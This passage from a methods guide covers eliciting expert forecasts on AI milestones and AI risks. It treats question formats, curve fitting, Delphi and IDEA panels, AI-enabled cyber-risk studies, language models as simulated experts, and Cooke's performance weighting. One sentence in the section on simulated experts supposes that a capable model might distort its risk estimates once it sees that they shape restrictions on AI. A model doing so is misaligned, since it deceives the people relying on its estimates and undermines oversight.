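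The facilitator asks how likely a system is to pass by 2100. The expert says 0.9 and leaves 0.1 for a major war, a lasting ban or an obstacle nobody has foreseen.

She gives 2029 as the earliest year in which a system could pass. The facilitator's junior colleague then brings up evidence about software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in April 2026 the longest such tasks took a human about 1.5 hours, and that the median LEAP expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported just over 3 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The colleague asks whether another jump like that could lead to a pass in 2028. She can imagine a company entering a much better system that it has not yet released, so she changes her answer to 2028.

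For the latest year, the facilitator asks her to assume that a system does pass by 2100, and to name a year with only a 1% chance that the first pass comes later. She says 2045. The facilitator then asks her to imagine that every system has failed through the 2060 trial, and to explain why. She says investors may have lost interest after a crash, or models may do each step well but still be unable to tell which results to trust. She moves her latest year to 2070.

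For the years in between, she gives a probability of 0.3 that the first pass comes by 2030, 0.6 by 2035, and 0.8 by 2040. Later, the facilitator asks how likely it is that the first pass comes after 2040 or not at all, and she says 0.3. The last two probabilities should add up to 1 but add up to 1.1, so at least one of them must be wrong. She realises she forgot about wars and bans when she said 0.8, and lowers it to 0.7.

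| Trial in January of | Probability that a system has passed by then |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 0 |
| 2030 | 0.30 |
| 2035 | 0.60 |
| 2040 | 0.70 |
| 2070 | 0.89 |
| 2100 | 0.90 |

The figure for 2070 is 0.9 times 0.99, because she gave that year assuming that a system does pass. Her unconditional median is about 2033.

Finally, the facilitator asks the expert which single year she considers most likely, and she says 2030. This is consistent with her later median, because a distribution with a long tail of late dates usually peaks before its median. The facilitator has to specify whether "best estimate" means the median or the most likely year. The facilitator would have objected to an answer of 2038, because the expert gave a probability of only 0.1 to the five trials from 2036 to 2040 combined and 0.3 to the five before them.

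### Quantiles, probabilities or chips

A facilitator can ask for the middle of the distribution in several ways. These are three versions of a question about the airport.

| Method | Question |
|---|---|
| Quantiles | What time would the drive exceed on only one trip in ten? |
| Probabilities at fixed values | How likely is the drive to take more than 50 minutes? |
| Chips in bins | How would you spread these 20 chips over columns of five minutes each? |

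Chips are a visual form of the fixed-value method, because the facilitator chooses the columns and the number of chips in each one shows its probability. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reports an experiment that compared quantiles with fixed values. Participants watched the results of simulated medical treatments, so the researchers could calculate what each person ought to believe. The two methods were about equally accurate, with some preference for fixed values using chips. The older experiment by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards found a large advantage for fixed values, but it used a different kind of task.

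Experts seem to have mixed feelings about chips. Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, interviewed seven cancer and urology specialists who had never expressed their uncertainty in numbers. The specialists used chips and a second method, in which they gave the lowest, highest and most likely values, and then a probability for each of four intervals that a spreadsheet calculated from the range. The six who completed both found chips easier, but four of them would choose the other method next time. One explained that it made them think more carefully. Six people are too few to settle which method is better, but their answers suggest that the easiest method may not be the one experts trust most.

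Chips also limit how small a probability the expert can show. With 20 chips, each represents 5%, so Morgan's colleague could not have shown his 2% chance that the drive would take over an hour. He would have needed 50 chips. For AI milestones, organisers can label one column "never", so that the expert sees this possibility throughout the task.

Even for a narrow milestone, experts' date forecasts differ depending on whether they are asked for quantiles or for probabilities at fixed years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, compared the two formats for the automation of retail sales work in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent asked for the probability by 2043 said 50%. Of those asked for the year in which the probability would reach 50%, only about 15% named 2043 or later.

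### What curve fitting does to the tails

An interview produces only a handful of points. Joining them with straight lines is enough for rough work, but analysts who want to use the answers in a model usually fit a smooth curve. They tend to choose from a few standard families, such as the bell-shaped normal distribution, the beta distribution for proportions, and the gamma distribution for quantities that can't be negative, such as waiting times.

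Each of these curves has two adjustable numbers, so an analyst can usually make it pass through two points but generally not a third. Respondents to the survey of AI researchers gave three points each, and the organisers fitted a gamma distribution to each set by minimising the squared errors in probability. Adamczewski found that a typical fit was acceptable, but the worst ones matched two points and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point.

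The squared error causes this because it penalizes a gap of 0.05 equally everywhere on the curve. Moving a probability from 0.50 to 0.55 changes the forecast only slightly, but moving it from 0.94 to 0.99 cuts the chance of a later date from 6% to 1%. In one case, a respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from 10% to 0.02%.

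Adamczewski recommends either a flexible curve that passes through all three points or a penalty that gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. The change made very little difference to the survey's combined results, so it matters mainly for estimating an individual expert's views on very early or very late dates.

The respondents never saw the curves that the organisers fitted to their answers. An interviewer can easily avoid this problem. Grigore and colleagues fitted a beta distribution while the expert was still in the room, asked whether it accurately matched the expert's belief, and let the expert change the answers. This seems worth doing in every interview, because only the expert can say whether the curve is right between and beyond the points they gave.

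An analyst who fits a standard curve directly to an expert's overall probabilities for a date removes any chance that the event never happens, because standard curves all climb to 1. The analyst should fit the curve only to G(t), the answers that assume the event happens, and then multiply by p. A survey that asks only for years has no obvious place for "never". In Adamczewski's data, researchers gave the number of years until the automation of every occupation would be 90% likely. The median answer was 100 years and the mean was about a million, so a few people must have typed enormous numbers, perhaps because they meant "never".

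### Can one distribution express what an expert knows?

Even a careful interviewer assumes that a single distribution can represent the expert's uncertainty. Millner and colleagues doubted this and tested it with a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds five red and five blue balls. A second urn also holds ten red or blue balls, but in unknown proportions. A person wins $100 by drawing the colour they bet on.

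Most people don't care which colour they bet on in either urn, which suggests that they give red a probability of 0.5 in both. Yet many would rather bet on red from the first urn than from the second. No single set of probabilities explains all these choices, because the two bets have the same prize and apparently the same chance of winning. These people seem to prefer a known chance to an unknown one, which decision theorists call ambiguity aversion.

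Millner and colleagues asked 29 climate scientists for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of their distributions for climate sensitivity, then offered them bets based on those values. Suppose a scientist gave a median of 3 °C and was equally happy to bet on a value above or below it. If she then preferred a bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls to a bet on sensitivity above 3 °C, a probability of 0.5 could not fully describe her view. The scientists also answered Ellsberg's original problem.

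| Choices on Ellsberg's problem | Climate bets fit a single distribution | Climate bets do not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a single set of probabilities | 18 | 2 |
| Do not fit | 6 | 3 |

Five of the 29 scientists, or 17%, made choices about the climate that no single distribution could explain. They included a third of those who showed ambiguity aversion on Ellsberg's problem, but only a tenth of the others. A scientist might prefer the urn for a reason unrelated to ambiguity, such as doubting that anyone could ever settle a bet about climate sensitivity, but that alone would not explain the link with Ellsberg's problem.

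The evidence for the link is fairly weak. If there were no link, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. If one of the three scientists in the bottom right of the table had chosen differently, the proportions would have been 22% and 10%. The link was stronger for bets on the 95% quantile, where past temperatures are least informative. Millner and colleagues argue that they chose an easy case, since climate sensitivity is one of the most studied quantities in the field, and they expect more ambiguity about aerosols and ocean currents. The same reasoning suggests even more ambiguity about the date of an AI milestone.

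The standard reply, which CCSP made before this experiment, is that a probability already expresses uncertainty. This answers people who want error bars on every number well enough, but it doesn't explain why five scientists made choices that no distribution fits. A better defence of elicitation is that a person can consider two bets equally likely to win and still dislike the one with unknown odds. The probabilities then fairly record what the person believes, even though they don't predict every choice.

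Millner and colleagues don't want to abandon elicitation, and they agree that existing studies contain useful information. They suggest testing experts with bets first. If an expert's choices don't fit a single distribution, the facilitator can ask for a range of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.5. Asking for a wider distribution may not be enough, because scientists with wide ranges didn't appear more likely to fail the test in the experiment. However, 29 people are too few to rule out a link.

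A facilitator can also ask how much an expert's probability might change with new evidence. CCSP accepts this question as meaningful, although most people find it hard to think about. The invented AI researcher gave a 0.3 probability of a pass by 2030. Suppose she expects to raise this to 0.5 if the best system completes at least 20 projects in the 2028 trial and lower it to 0.1 if it doesn't, and she considers the two results equally likely. The average is still 0.3, as it should be, but readers now know how much one more trial could change her estimate.

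## Running several rounds with a group

The climate interviewers questioned experts one at a time so that the experts couldn't influence one another. But an expert interviewed alone may never learn that a colleague has seen an important result or understood the question differently. Many organisers therefore let experts compare answers and then revise them.

### What experts learn from each other

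In *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*, Singh, Sinner and colleagues (2017) tested this with people who knew two bays in New Zealand. The experts ranked threats to fishing, shellfish farming, recreation and wildlife, and estimated the damage from each on a scale from 0 to 1. They answered alone, attended a workshop, then answered alone again.

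In the interviews, some experts named farming as a major threat, while others named forestry or land clearing. At the workshop, they realised many of them were worried about the same thing, the soil these activities wash into the sea. The recreation experts did not rank soil among their main threats until they heard from the fisheries and wildlife experts.

Singh and colleagues had listed four possible effects of the workshop, which they could tell apart from the experts' best estimates and ranges.

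| Effect of discussion | Best estimates | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Experts suppress their doubts to keep the peace ("groupthink") | Move together | Narrow |
| Like-minded experts form camps and reinforce each other | Move apart | Narrow |
| Experts lose confidence in their own views | Move apart | Widen |
| Experts clear up misunderstandings and notice what they don't know | Move together | Widen |

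The results matched the last row. Among the 14 experts who answered both times, best estimates moved closer to the group's mean by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, depending on the subject, and ranges widened by 0.09 to 0.16. Wider ranges are usually an improvement, because most experts start with ranges that are too narrow. But the study had no comparison group, so the experts may have changed their answers simply because they had more time to think. It also couldn't show that the new answers were more accurate, because nobody knew the true damage.

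Discussion can also do harm. Junior experts may defer to a famous colleague, and a confident speaker may take up most of the time. Organisers can reduce both problems by hiding names and collecting the final answers privately. Neither measure helps when everyone shares the same mistake. If all the experts trust the same flawed paper, discussing it will probably make them more sure of it.

### Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield method

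In a Delphi study, the experts never meet. They all receive the same briefing, and each sends the facilitator an estimate with written reasons. The facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the estimates and arguments, including the reasons behind unusual answers. The experts then revise their estimates. The facilitator repeats this for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study typically takes three to four months.

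IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The experts first investigate the question and answer it alone. They then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, in a meeting or online, to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test arguments. They don't have to agree. Afterwards each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the organisers aggregate these estimates with a formula.

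In the Sheffield method, the group has to agree on one distribution. The experts review the evidence together and write down their own judgements, which the facilitator displays as curves. They discuss the differences, then consider what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The facilitator draws a curve for that observer, and the group adjusts it until everyone accepts it as reasonable. An expert can accept the curve without giving up a different personal opinion. If the group can't agree, organisers may average the competing views.

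Hanea and colleagues report that current advice for IDEA and the Sheffield method is to use four to ten experts, since larger groups are hard to manage. Both methods need a facilitator who can run a discussion, but Hanea and colleagues know of no study that measures how much the facilitator affects the group.

### IDEA's four-part question

For each quantity, IDEA asks the expert:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
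2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, as a percentage, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

As mentioned earlier, this format seems to reduce overconfidence. Because experts choose their own confidence levels, one may give a 60% range and another a 95% range. The organisers have to convert these to a common level before comparing them. If L, H and B are the lowest, highest and best values, C is the expert's confidence and S is the common level, the usual conversion is

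new lowest = B − (B − L) × S/C

new highest = B + (H − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert estimates how many criminal groups will carry out a certain kind of attack next year. Her best estimate is 200, and she is 60% confident that the number will be between 100 and 400. To convert this to a 90% range, the organisers multiply the distance from 200 to each end of the range by 1.5, which gives a range of 50 to 500. If the new lowest value were negative, they would replace it with zero.

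This conversion is approximate. In a bell-shaped distribution, a 90% range is about 1.95 times as wide as a 60% range, so multiplying the 60% range by 1.5 gives a 90% range that is too narrow. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, avoid the problem by fitting a curve directly to each expert's limits and stated confidence.

Upper and lower limits are harder to interpret when the quantity is itself a probability. The share of ransomware attacks that succeed has a true value, so an expert can give a range for it. But if an expert says the chance of AGI by 2030 is between 20% and 40%, no later observation could show whether the true chance was in that range. Hanea and colleagues still recommend asking for limits for such one-off events, because it may help people think about their best estimate. They recommend using only the best estimate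 in calculations, and add that few studies have tested whether asking for limits helps.

### Does discussion make the answers more accurate?

Experts' answers usually move closer together after feedback, but this alone doesn't make the group more accurate. Suppose four experts give an event probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 80%, and each then moves halfway towards the group's mean of 35%. The gap between the highest and lowest answers shrinks from 70 points to 35, but the mean is still 35%. The mean improves only if the experts who were most wrong move further than the others. This can happen if people with weak reasons defer to people with strong ones, but people can also defer to an expert who is merely confident.

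Experiments give moderate support for running several rounds. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than the average estimate of people who received no feedback in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Many of these experiments used students instead of experts. For IDEA, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 study in which discussion improved accuracy. Hanea and colleagues know of no experiment large enough to show whether IDEA or the Sheffield method works better.

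### Two groups, two answers

Murray and colleagues' own study shows that discussion can create agreement without settling a question. They wanted to know how much a language model would help a criminal group create and deploy malware. The organisers told the experts that a group without AI has a 25% chance of success. They presented five hacking puzzles from the benchmark Cybench in order of difficulty. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest one its language model could solve.

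Seven experts, split into two groups that received the same material, answered all the questions in a two-hour online workshop. They had seven and a half minutes per puzzle for a first estimate, five for discussion and two and a half for a second estimate. These were their answers for the second puzzle, which the fastest human team had solved in 42 minutes.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
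|---|---|---|
| Group A, four experts | 35% to 55%, mean 43% | 35% to 45%, mean 41.5% |
| Group B, three experts | 25% to 30%, mean 27% | 27% to 28%, mean 28% |

Members of each group moved closer to agreement with one another, but the two groups' means stayed about 14 points apart. Group A argued that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B replied that real malware development is much messier than a puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. If the organisers had run only group B, they would have seen three experts agree almost perfectly on 28% and had no sign that other specialists would disagree. Splitting a panel in two is an easy way to check for this.

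Discussion helped with at least one answer. On the first puzzle, an expert in group B began with 75%, far above everyone else, and lowered it to 30%. Several experts had misread the early questions, so this expert was probably correcting a mistake rather than giving in to the group. The organisers still had to exclude two experts' answers because of misunderstandings.

Across both groups, the study estimated a 30–35% chance of success with the language models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. The 25% starting figure may have anchored these estimates, and some participants said the increasing difficulty of the puzzles encouraged them to raise their answer each time. Because the study had so few experts and so little time, the reasons for the disagreement are more useful than the percentages.

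### A whole ransomware model

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach from one step of an attack to the expected yearly damage. They calculated this as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises all four numbers by half, the damage becomes about five times as large, because 1.5 to the fourth power is about 5.06. Moderate errors in the inputs can therefore multiply into a very large error in the total.

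The organisers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, in which criminals use ransomware against smaller companies. The experts estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, so each had to answer the four-part question 50 times and give reasons. They did this in their own time, discussed the results in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then answered all the questions again. Murray and colleagues say that one such model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

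The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1 while the number of attackers has no upper limit. They also disagreed more about quantities as the imagined AI became more capable. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value for a world without AI, which suggests that even a long process that includes discussion can miss mistakes.

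The organisers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's mean. If all the experts have equally good information, an expert who finds that the others disagree should usually become less sure. The correlation between distance from the mean and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts and averaged 0.38. Some experts therefore seem to have taken little account of their colleagues' disagreement, though an expert with better evidence would be right to do so.

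### How 272 experts rated the harms of AI

Delphi can handle far larger groups because nobody has to manage a conversation. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three anonymous rounds between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. Between rounds, participants saw charts of the group's answers and read other people's reasons with the names removed.

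The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These were the mean probabilities of catastrophic harm for four of the risks rated most severe.

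| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, five were still above 10% and all 24 were at 5% or more.

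These figures look more precise than they are. A harm could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. One expert may have been thinking of deaths and another of money. The 12.8% for false information, for example, is not the probability that false information kills a million people. The question fails the clarity test, and further rounds can't fix that unless participants notice the problem and the organisers change the wording.

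The scenario with mitigations was also vague. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. The fall from 21.5% to 12% therefore reflects both experts' opinions about how well mitigations work and their guesses about which ones the scenario included.

Many of the risks overlap, so their probabilities can't be combined as if the risks were independent. For example, an AI-assisted biological attack could count both as a weapon and as a dangerous capability. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18), but Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the outcomes are probably correlated.

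The choice of participants may also have raised the numbers, since people who specialise in a risk and agree to answer a long survey about it may be unusually worried. Dropout can also distort the results of any Delphi study. If the 58 people who left this one disagreed with the majority more often than those who stayed, the final round would show more agreement than the full panel had.

The study is more useful for comparing risks than for estimating how likely any one of them is. Even the ranking is uncertain in places, because different experts rated different risks, and some risks were rated by as few as 34 experts.

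### Language models as stand-in experts

The ransomware panel took weeks to complete one scenario, and Murray and colleagues had nine, so they also tried simulating experts with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists and asked it to answer as each one. On the scenario that humans had also judged, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and at most 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities in the damage formula were 70% lower, the total would be 97% lower.

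The simulated experts also made mistakes, sometimes estimating that a more capable AI would help attackers less, although the instructions said it could do everything the weaker one could. They estimated that the best AI systems available in late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two. Murray and colleagues attribute the two reductions partly to ranges that were too narrow and symmetrical, which left out the possibility of very large losses. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

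Lorenz and Fritz ran a fuller imitation of Delphi, which they call Scalable Delphi. A language model plays five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. Each gives an estimate with reasons, the model acts as facilitator and writes an anonymous summary, and the simulated experts then revise their answers.

In the first test, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI system's known benchmark score and asked the panel to predict it from the other systems' scores. The table shows the average errors, in percentage points, for panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

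| Benchmark | Error of the two panels | Error from guessing the other systems' average |
|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 and 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 and 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 and 4.9 | 16.7 |

These are good predictions, but the task was fairly easy for a language model. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the AI systems and benchmarks, the panels could no longer tell strong systems from weak ones on Cybench or CyberGym. The panels had apparently relied on what they already knew about the named systems. This test used only one round, so it doesn't show that simulated discussion adds anything. The panels' ranges were less reliable than their best estimates and contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

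Five simulated experts also vary much less than five people. In the ransomware scenario, different characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question in the first round, and by only 0.5 points after feedback. The same character played by different models still differed by 4.4 points. If the errors of five simulated experts had a correlation of 0.9, they would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent experts under the formula given earlier for panel size. An organiser who wants a second opinion would do better to use a different model than to invent another character.

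### Does agreement with people show accuracy?

Lorenz and Fritz also used simulated panels to repeat three human studies. In the malware study, the two human groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel was within 5 points of group A, while the Claude Opus 4.1 panel gave higher estimates than either group. Murray and colleagues found in earlier tests that their simulated experts resembled the more cautious humans. So a language model can agree closely with some experts and disagree with others, and an organiser could change the result by choosing a different model.

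Another difficulty arose in the ransomware study, where the simulated experts at first gave ransom sizes far below the human estimates. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000, and the written reasons showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two numbers to get $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, the GPT-5.1 panel's answers were within 6% of the human median. The original wording was ambiguous, so the correction was reasonable. But the human answers had revealed the problem, and an organiser who used only language models would not have had that warning.

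The third study was about how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. For 2050 with strong warming, the simulated panels gave a median of about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 from the human experts. When Lorenz and Fritz added observations published after the human study, the GPT-5.1 panel lowered its estimates by 11% to 28%, moving even further from the experts. Comparing the panel with the earlier experts can't show whether the newer evidence made its estimates more or less accurate.

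Language models and experts can also be wrong for the same reasons, because the models learn from the papers that experts write and read. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their answers independently. Lorenz and Fritz accept this limit and treat agreement as supporting evidence rather than proof.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to describe further problems. Language models may do worse on topics that their training data covers poorly, which are likely to include new kinds of AI risk. Using AI to judge the dangers of AI is also somewhat circular. A highly capable model might recognise that its answers will affect how people restrict such systems, and distort those answers. Policymakers may also distrust simulated experts even if their forecasts are good.

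The workshop participants still wanted to explore using language models as simulated experts, because few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Jackson and colleagues favour combining language models with human oversight. It would be sensible to have language models test the wording of questions and make rough estimates for a large risk model. The organisers could then identify which estimates affect the total most and ask human experts about those. To find out whether simulated experts are accurate, researchers need to test them on similar questions whose answers became known only after the model's training.

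### Choosing between interviews, rounds and a meeting

Separate interviews are best when the aim is to show how widely experts disagree, or when a question needs hours of explanation. They also suit a small field in which everyone knows who the leading figures are. The experts cannot correct one another directly, but the facilitator can pass on an argument without saying who made it.

Delphi's anonymous rounds suit large or scattered panels and experts who can't speak freely. An employee of an AI company may be more willing to contradict the company's public forecasts in an unsigned comment than in a meeting. The method works less well when the question is complicated, because a misunderstanding that two people could clear up in a minute may last until the next round.

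A meeting is most useful when experts know different parts of the answer, as on a panel that mixes machine-learning researchers with economists. IDEA suits organisers who want to keep the remaining disagreement visible. The Sheffield method suits a decision-maker who needs one distribution that the whole group can defend, but it puts more pressure on dissenters to give way.

Organisers can also combine these approaches. They could interview eight experts separately, then hold two meetings of four with the same briefing and collect each expert's final answer privately. If they publish the answers given before and after the meetings, along with each expert's reasons for changing, readers can judge whether a new argument persuaded the experts or they moved towards the group.

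## Combining experts' distributions

At the end of an elicitation, the organisers have one distribution from each expert. They can publish these side by side, as Morgan's group did for the climate, or pool them into a single distribution.

### The case for keeping experts apart

Morgan generally prefers not to pool experts' distributions. If experts rely on very different theories of how something works, the average may not represent anyone's judgement. CCSP's *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008) recommends working out the consequences of each expert's view separately, so that decision-makers can see whether the disagreement matters. It cites Keith's *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996), among others, for this advice.

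How organisers choose a panel is another reason for caution. If they invite two people from each of four schools of thought, an equally weighted average gives each school a quarter of the weight, regardless of how good its evidence is.

Morgan also warns against feeding a pooled distribution into a nonlinear model, one whose output does not change in proportion to its inputs. Suppose one expert expects 100 cyberattacks with a 10% success rate, and another expects 1,000 attacks with a 1% success rate. Both expect 10 successful attacks. An analyst who averages each input separately gets 550 attacks and a 5.5% success rate, which gives about 30 successful attacks, three times what either expert expects. The analyst can avoid this by running the model once for each expert and averaging the results.

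If a model has only one uncertain input, its average output is the same whether the analyst averages the experts' probabilities before running it or averages the results afterwards. Averaging the experts' values instead can still mislead. If one expert expects the sea to rise by 0.5 metres and another expects 1.5, an analyst who averages their estimates would conclude that a wall built for 1 metre will just hold, although the second expert expects a flood.

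### Why a decision may need one distribution

A city can build only one sea wall at a given spot, but its planners need to combine the experts' distributions only if they lead to different heights. In that case, the planners have to decide how much to rely on each expert, even if they never write the weights down. A formula makes those weights visible, so other people can criticise them.

Organisers who pool experts' distributions can also publish the individual ones. This seems the best policy in most cases, because readers who distrust the weights can then try others.

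### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

The organiser can pool experts' distributions in two simple ways. To average probabilities, the organiser picks a year and averages the experts' probabilities that the AI milestone will arrive by then. To average quantiles, the organiser picks a probability and averages the years by which the experts give the milestone that probability of arriving.

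| Milestone arrives by | Expert A | Expert B | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| 2040 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2060 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.725 |

Averaging the experts' probabilities gives a pooled median of 2040, the year the average reaches 0.5. Averaging quantiles instead puts it at 2045, midway between A's median of 2030 and B's of 2060.

The two methods differ even more in how they treat the spread. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 2028 to 2032 and another's is 2050 to 2060. Averaging quantiles gives a range of 2039 to 2046, which lies entirely in years that both experts consider very unlikely. The width of this range is always the average of the widths of the experts' ranges, however much the experts disagree. Averaging probabilities gives a range that starts at the first expert's 10% quantile and ends at the second's 90% quantile, so it covers nearly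 all the years from 2028 to 2060.

Averaging quantiles makes some sense if all the experts are reading the same evidence and differ only through small personal errors, because averaging cancels some of those errors. In that case, averaging probabilities would give too wide a range. But most experts start with ranges that are too narrow, so averaging quantiles, which ignores their disagreement, is likely to leave the combined distribution overconfident.

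The evidence supports this worry. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* (Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke, 2016) checked averaged quantiles against known answers from 33 expert panels. For 18 of the panels, a standard statistical test would reject the pooled ranges as a fit to the answers at the 5% level. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) compared single best estimates across 49 studies. The average of the experts' medians was typically 29% further from the truth than the median of their averaged probabilities.

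Averaging quantiles also fails when an expert thinks a milestone will probably never arrive, because that expert has no median date to average. Averaging probabilities still works, because the expert can give a probability for every year.

### Cooke's classical model

Both methods can give some experts more weight than others. Cooke (2006), in *Expert Judgment*, reports that weighting experts by how often other researchers cite them performs no better than the alternatives. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, which weights experts by their performance on a test.

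The test consists of seed questions, whose answers the facilitator knows or will soon know. The experts answer them in the same way as the real questions. In the version that *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* describes, they give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These divide the possible values into four intervals, and a well-calibrated expert should find that the true values fall into them with these probabilities:

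p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

The facilitator counts how many true values fall into each interval and divides by the number of questions, N, to get the actual shares s₁ to s₄. The gap between the actual and expected shares is

G = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where Σ means adding up the four intervals, and an empty interval adds nothing. The statistical accuracy score, C, is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would have a gap at least this large by chance. The facilitator finds it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for comparing counts with expectations.

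Suppose there are ten seed questions. If one true value falls in an expert's lowest interval, four in each of the two middle intervals and one in the highest, the gap is 0.89 and the score is about 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. If the counts are instead 4, 1, 2 and 3, seven true values fall outside the expert's 90% ranges, when about one should. The gap is then 21.1 and the score about 0.0001.

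An expert could get a good accuracy score with very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes an interval that covers all the experts' quantiles and the true value, and extends it a little at both ends. If rᵢ is the share of this interval that lies in the expert's interval i, the information for the question is

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

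This form assumes that every value in the extended interval is equally likely before anyone has answered. If the interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert with quantiles of 10, 30 and 50 has an information score of 0.58. An expert with quantiles of 20, 30 and 40, a range half as wide, scores 1.16, twice as high. The analyst averages each expert's scores over all the seed questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to C × I if C meets a chosen cutoff, and is zero otherwise. The next table shows the result for three experts with ten seed questions and no cutoff.

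| Counts in the four intervals | Accuracy | Information | Accuracy × information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 43% |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 1.16 | 0.64 | 57% |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 0.0001 | 1.16 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

An overconfident expert gets almost no weight despite giving narrow ranges. Accuracy scores can differ by factors of thousands, while information scores on the same panel typically differ by a factor of less than three. Information scores therefore mainly affect the relative weights of experts with similar accuracy. The analyst then uses the weights to average the experts' probabilities on the real questions.

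The cutoff is there so that experts who want a high score in the long run do best by stating their true beliefs. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) describes three ways to set it. The analyst can try different cutoffs and keep the one that gives the pool the best score on the seed questions, which usually leaves only one or two experts with any weight. A fixed cutoff of 0.05 or 0.01 usually keeps more experts, and a very low one keeps them all.

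With only ten questions, an average of 0.5 true values should fall in each of a well-calibrated expert's outer intervals, so one more or one fewer changes the score a lot. Cooke accepts that ten questions reveal only large differences between experts, but he considers this enough because the differences usually are large. In most studies, the best expert's accuracy score is at least 10,000 times the worst expert's.

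### Do performance weights work?

Weights based on seed questions will look good on those same questions, so Cooke and colleagues used about 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights and the rest to compare the performance-weighted pool with an equal-weighted one. They averaged the results over every possible split. With ten seed questions, for example, there are 45 ways to choose the two that are left out.

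The performance-weighted pool had the higher combined score (accuracy times information) in 42 of 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of so many wins would be less than one in five million. That figure is too low, because it is correct only if the studies are independent, and six of them assessed grants for children's health insurance in a single project. Even with those six counted as one, the result is very unlikely to be luck.

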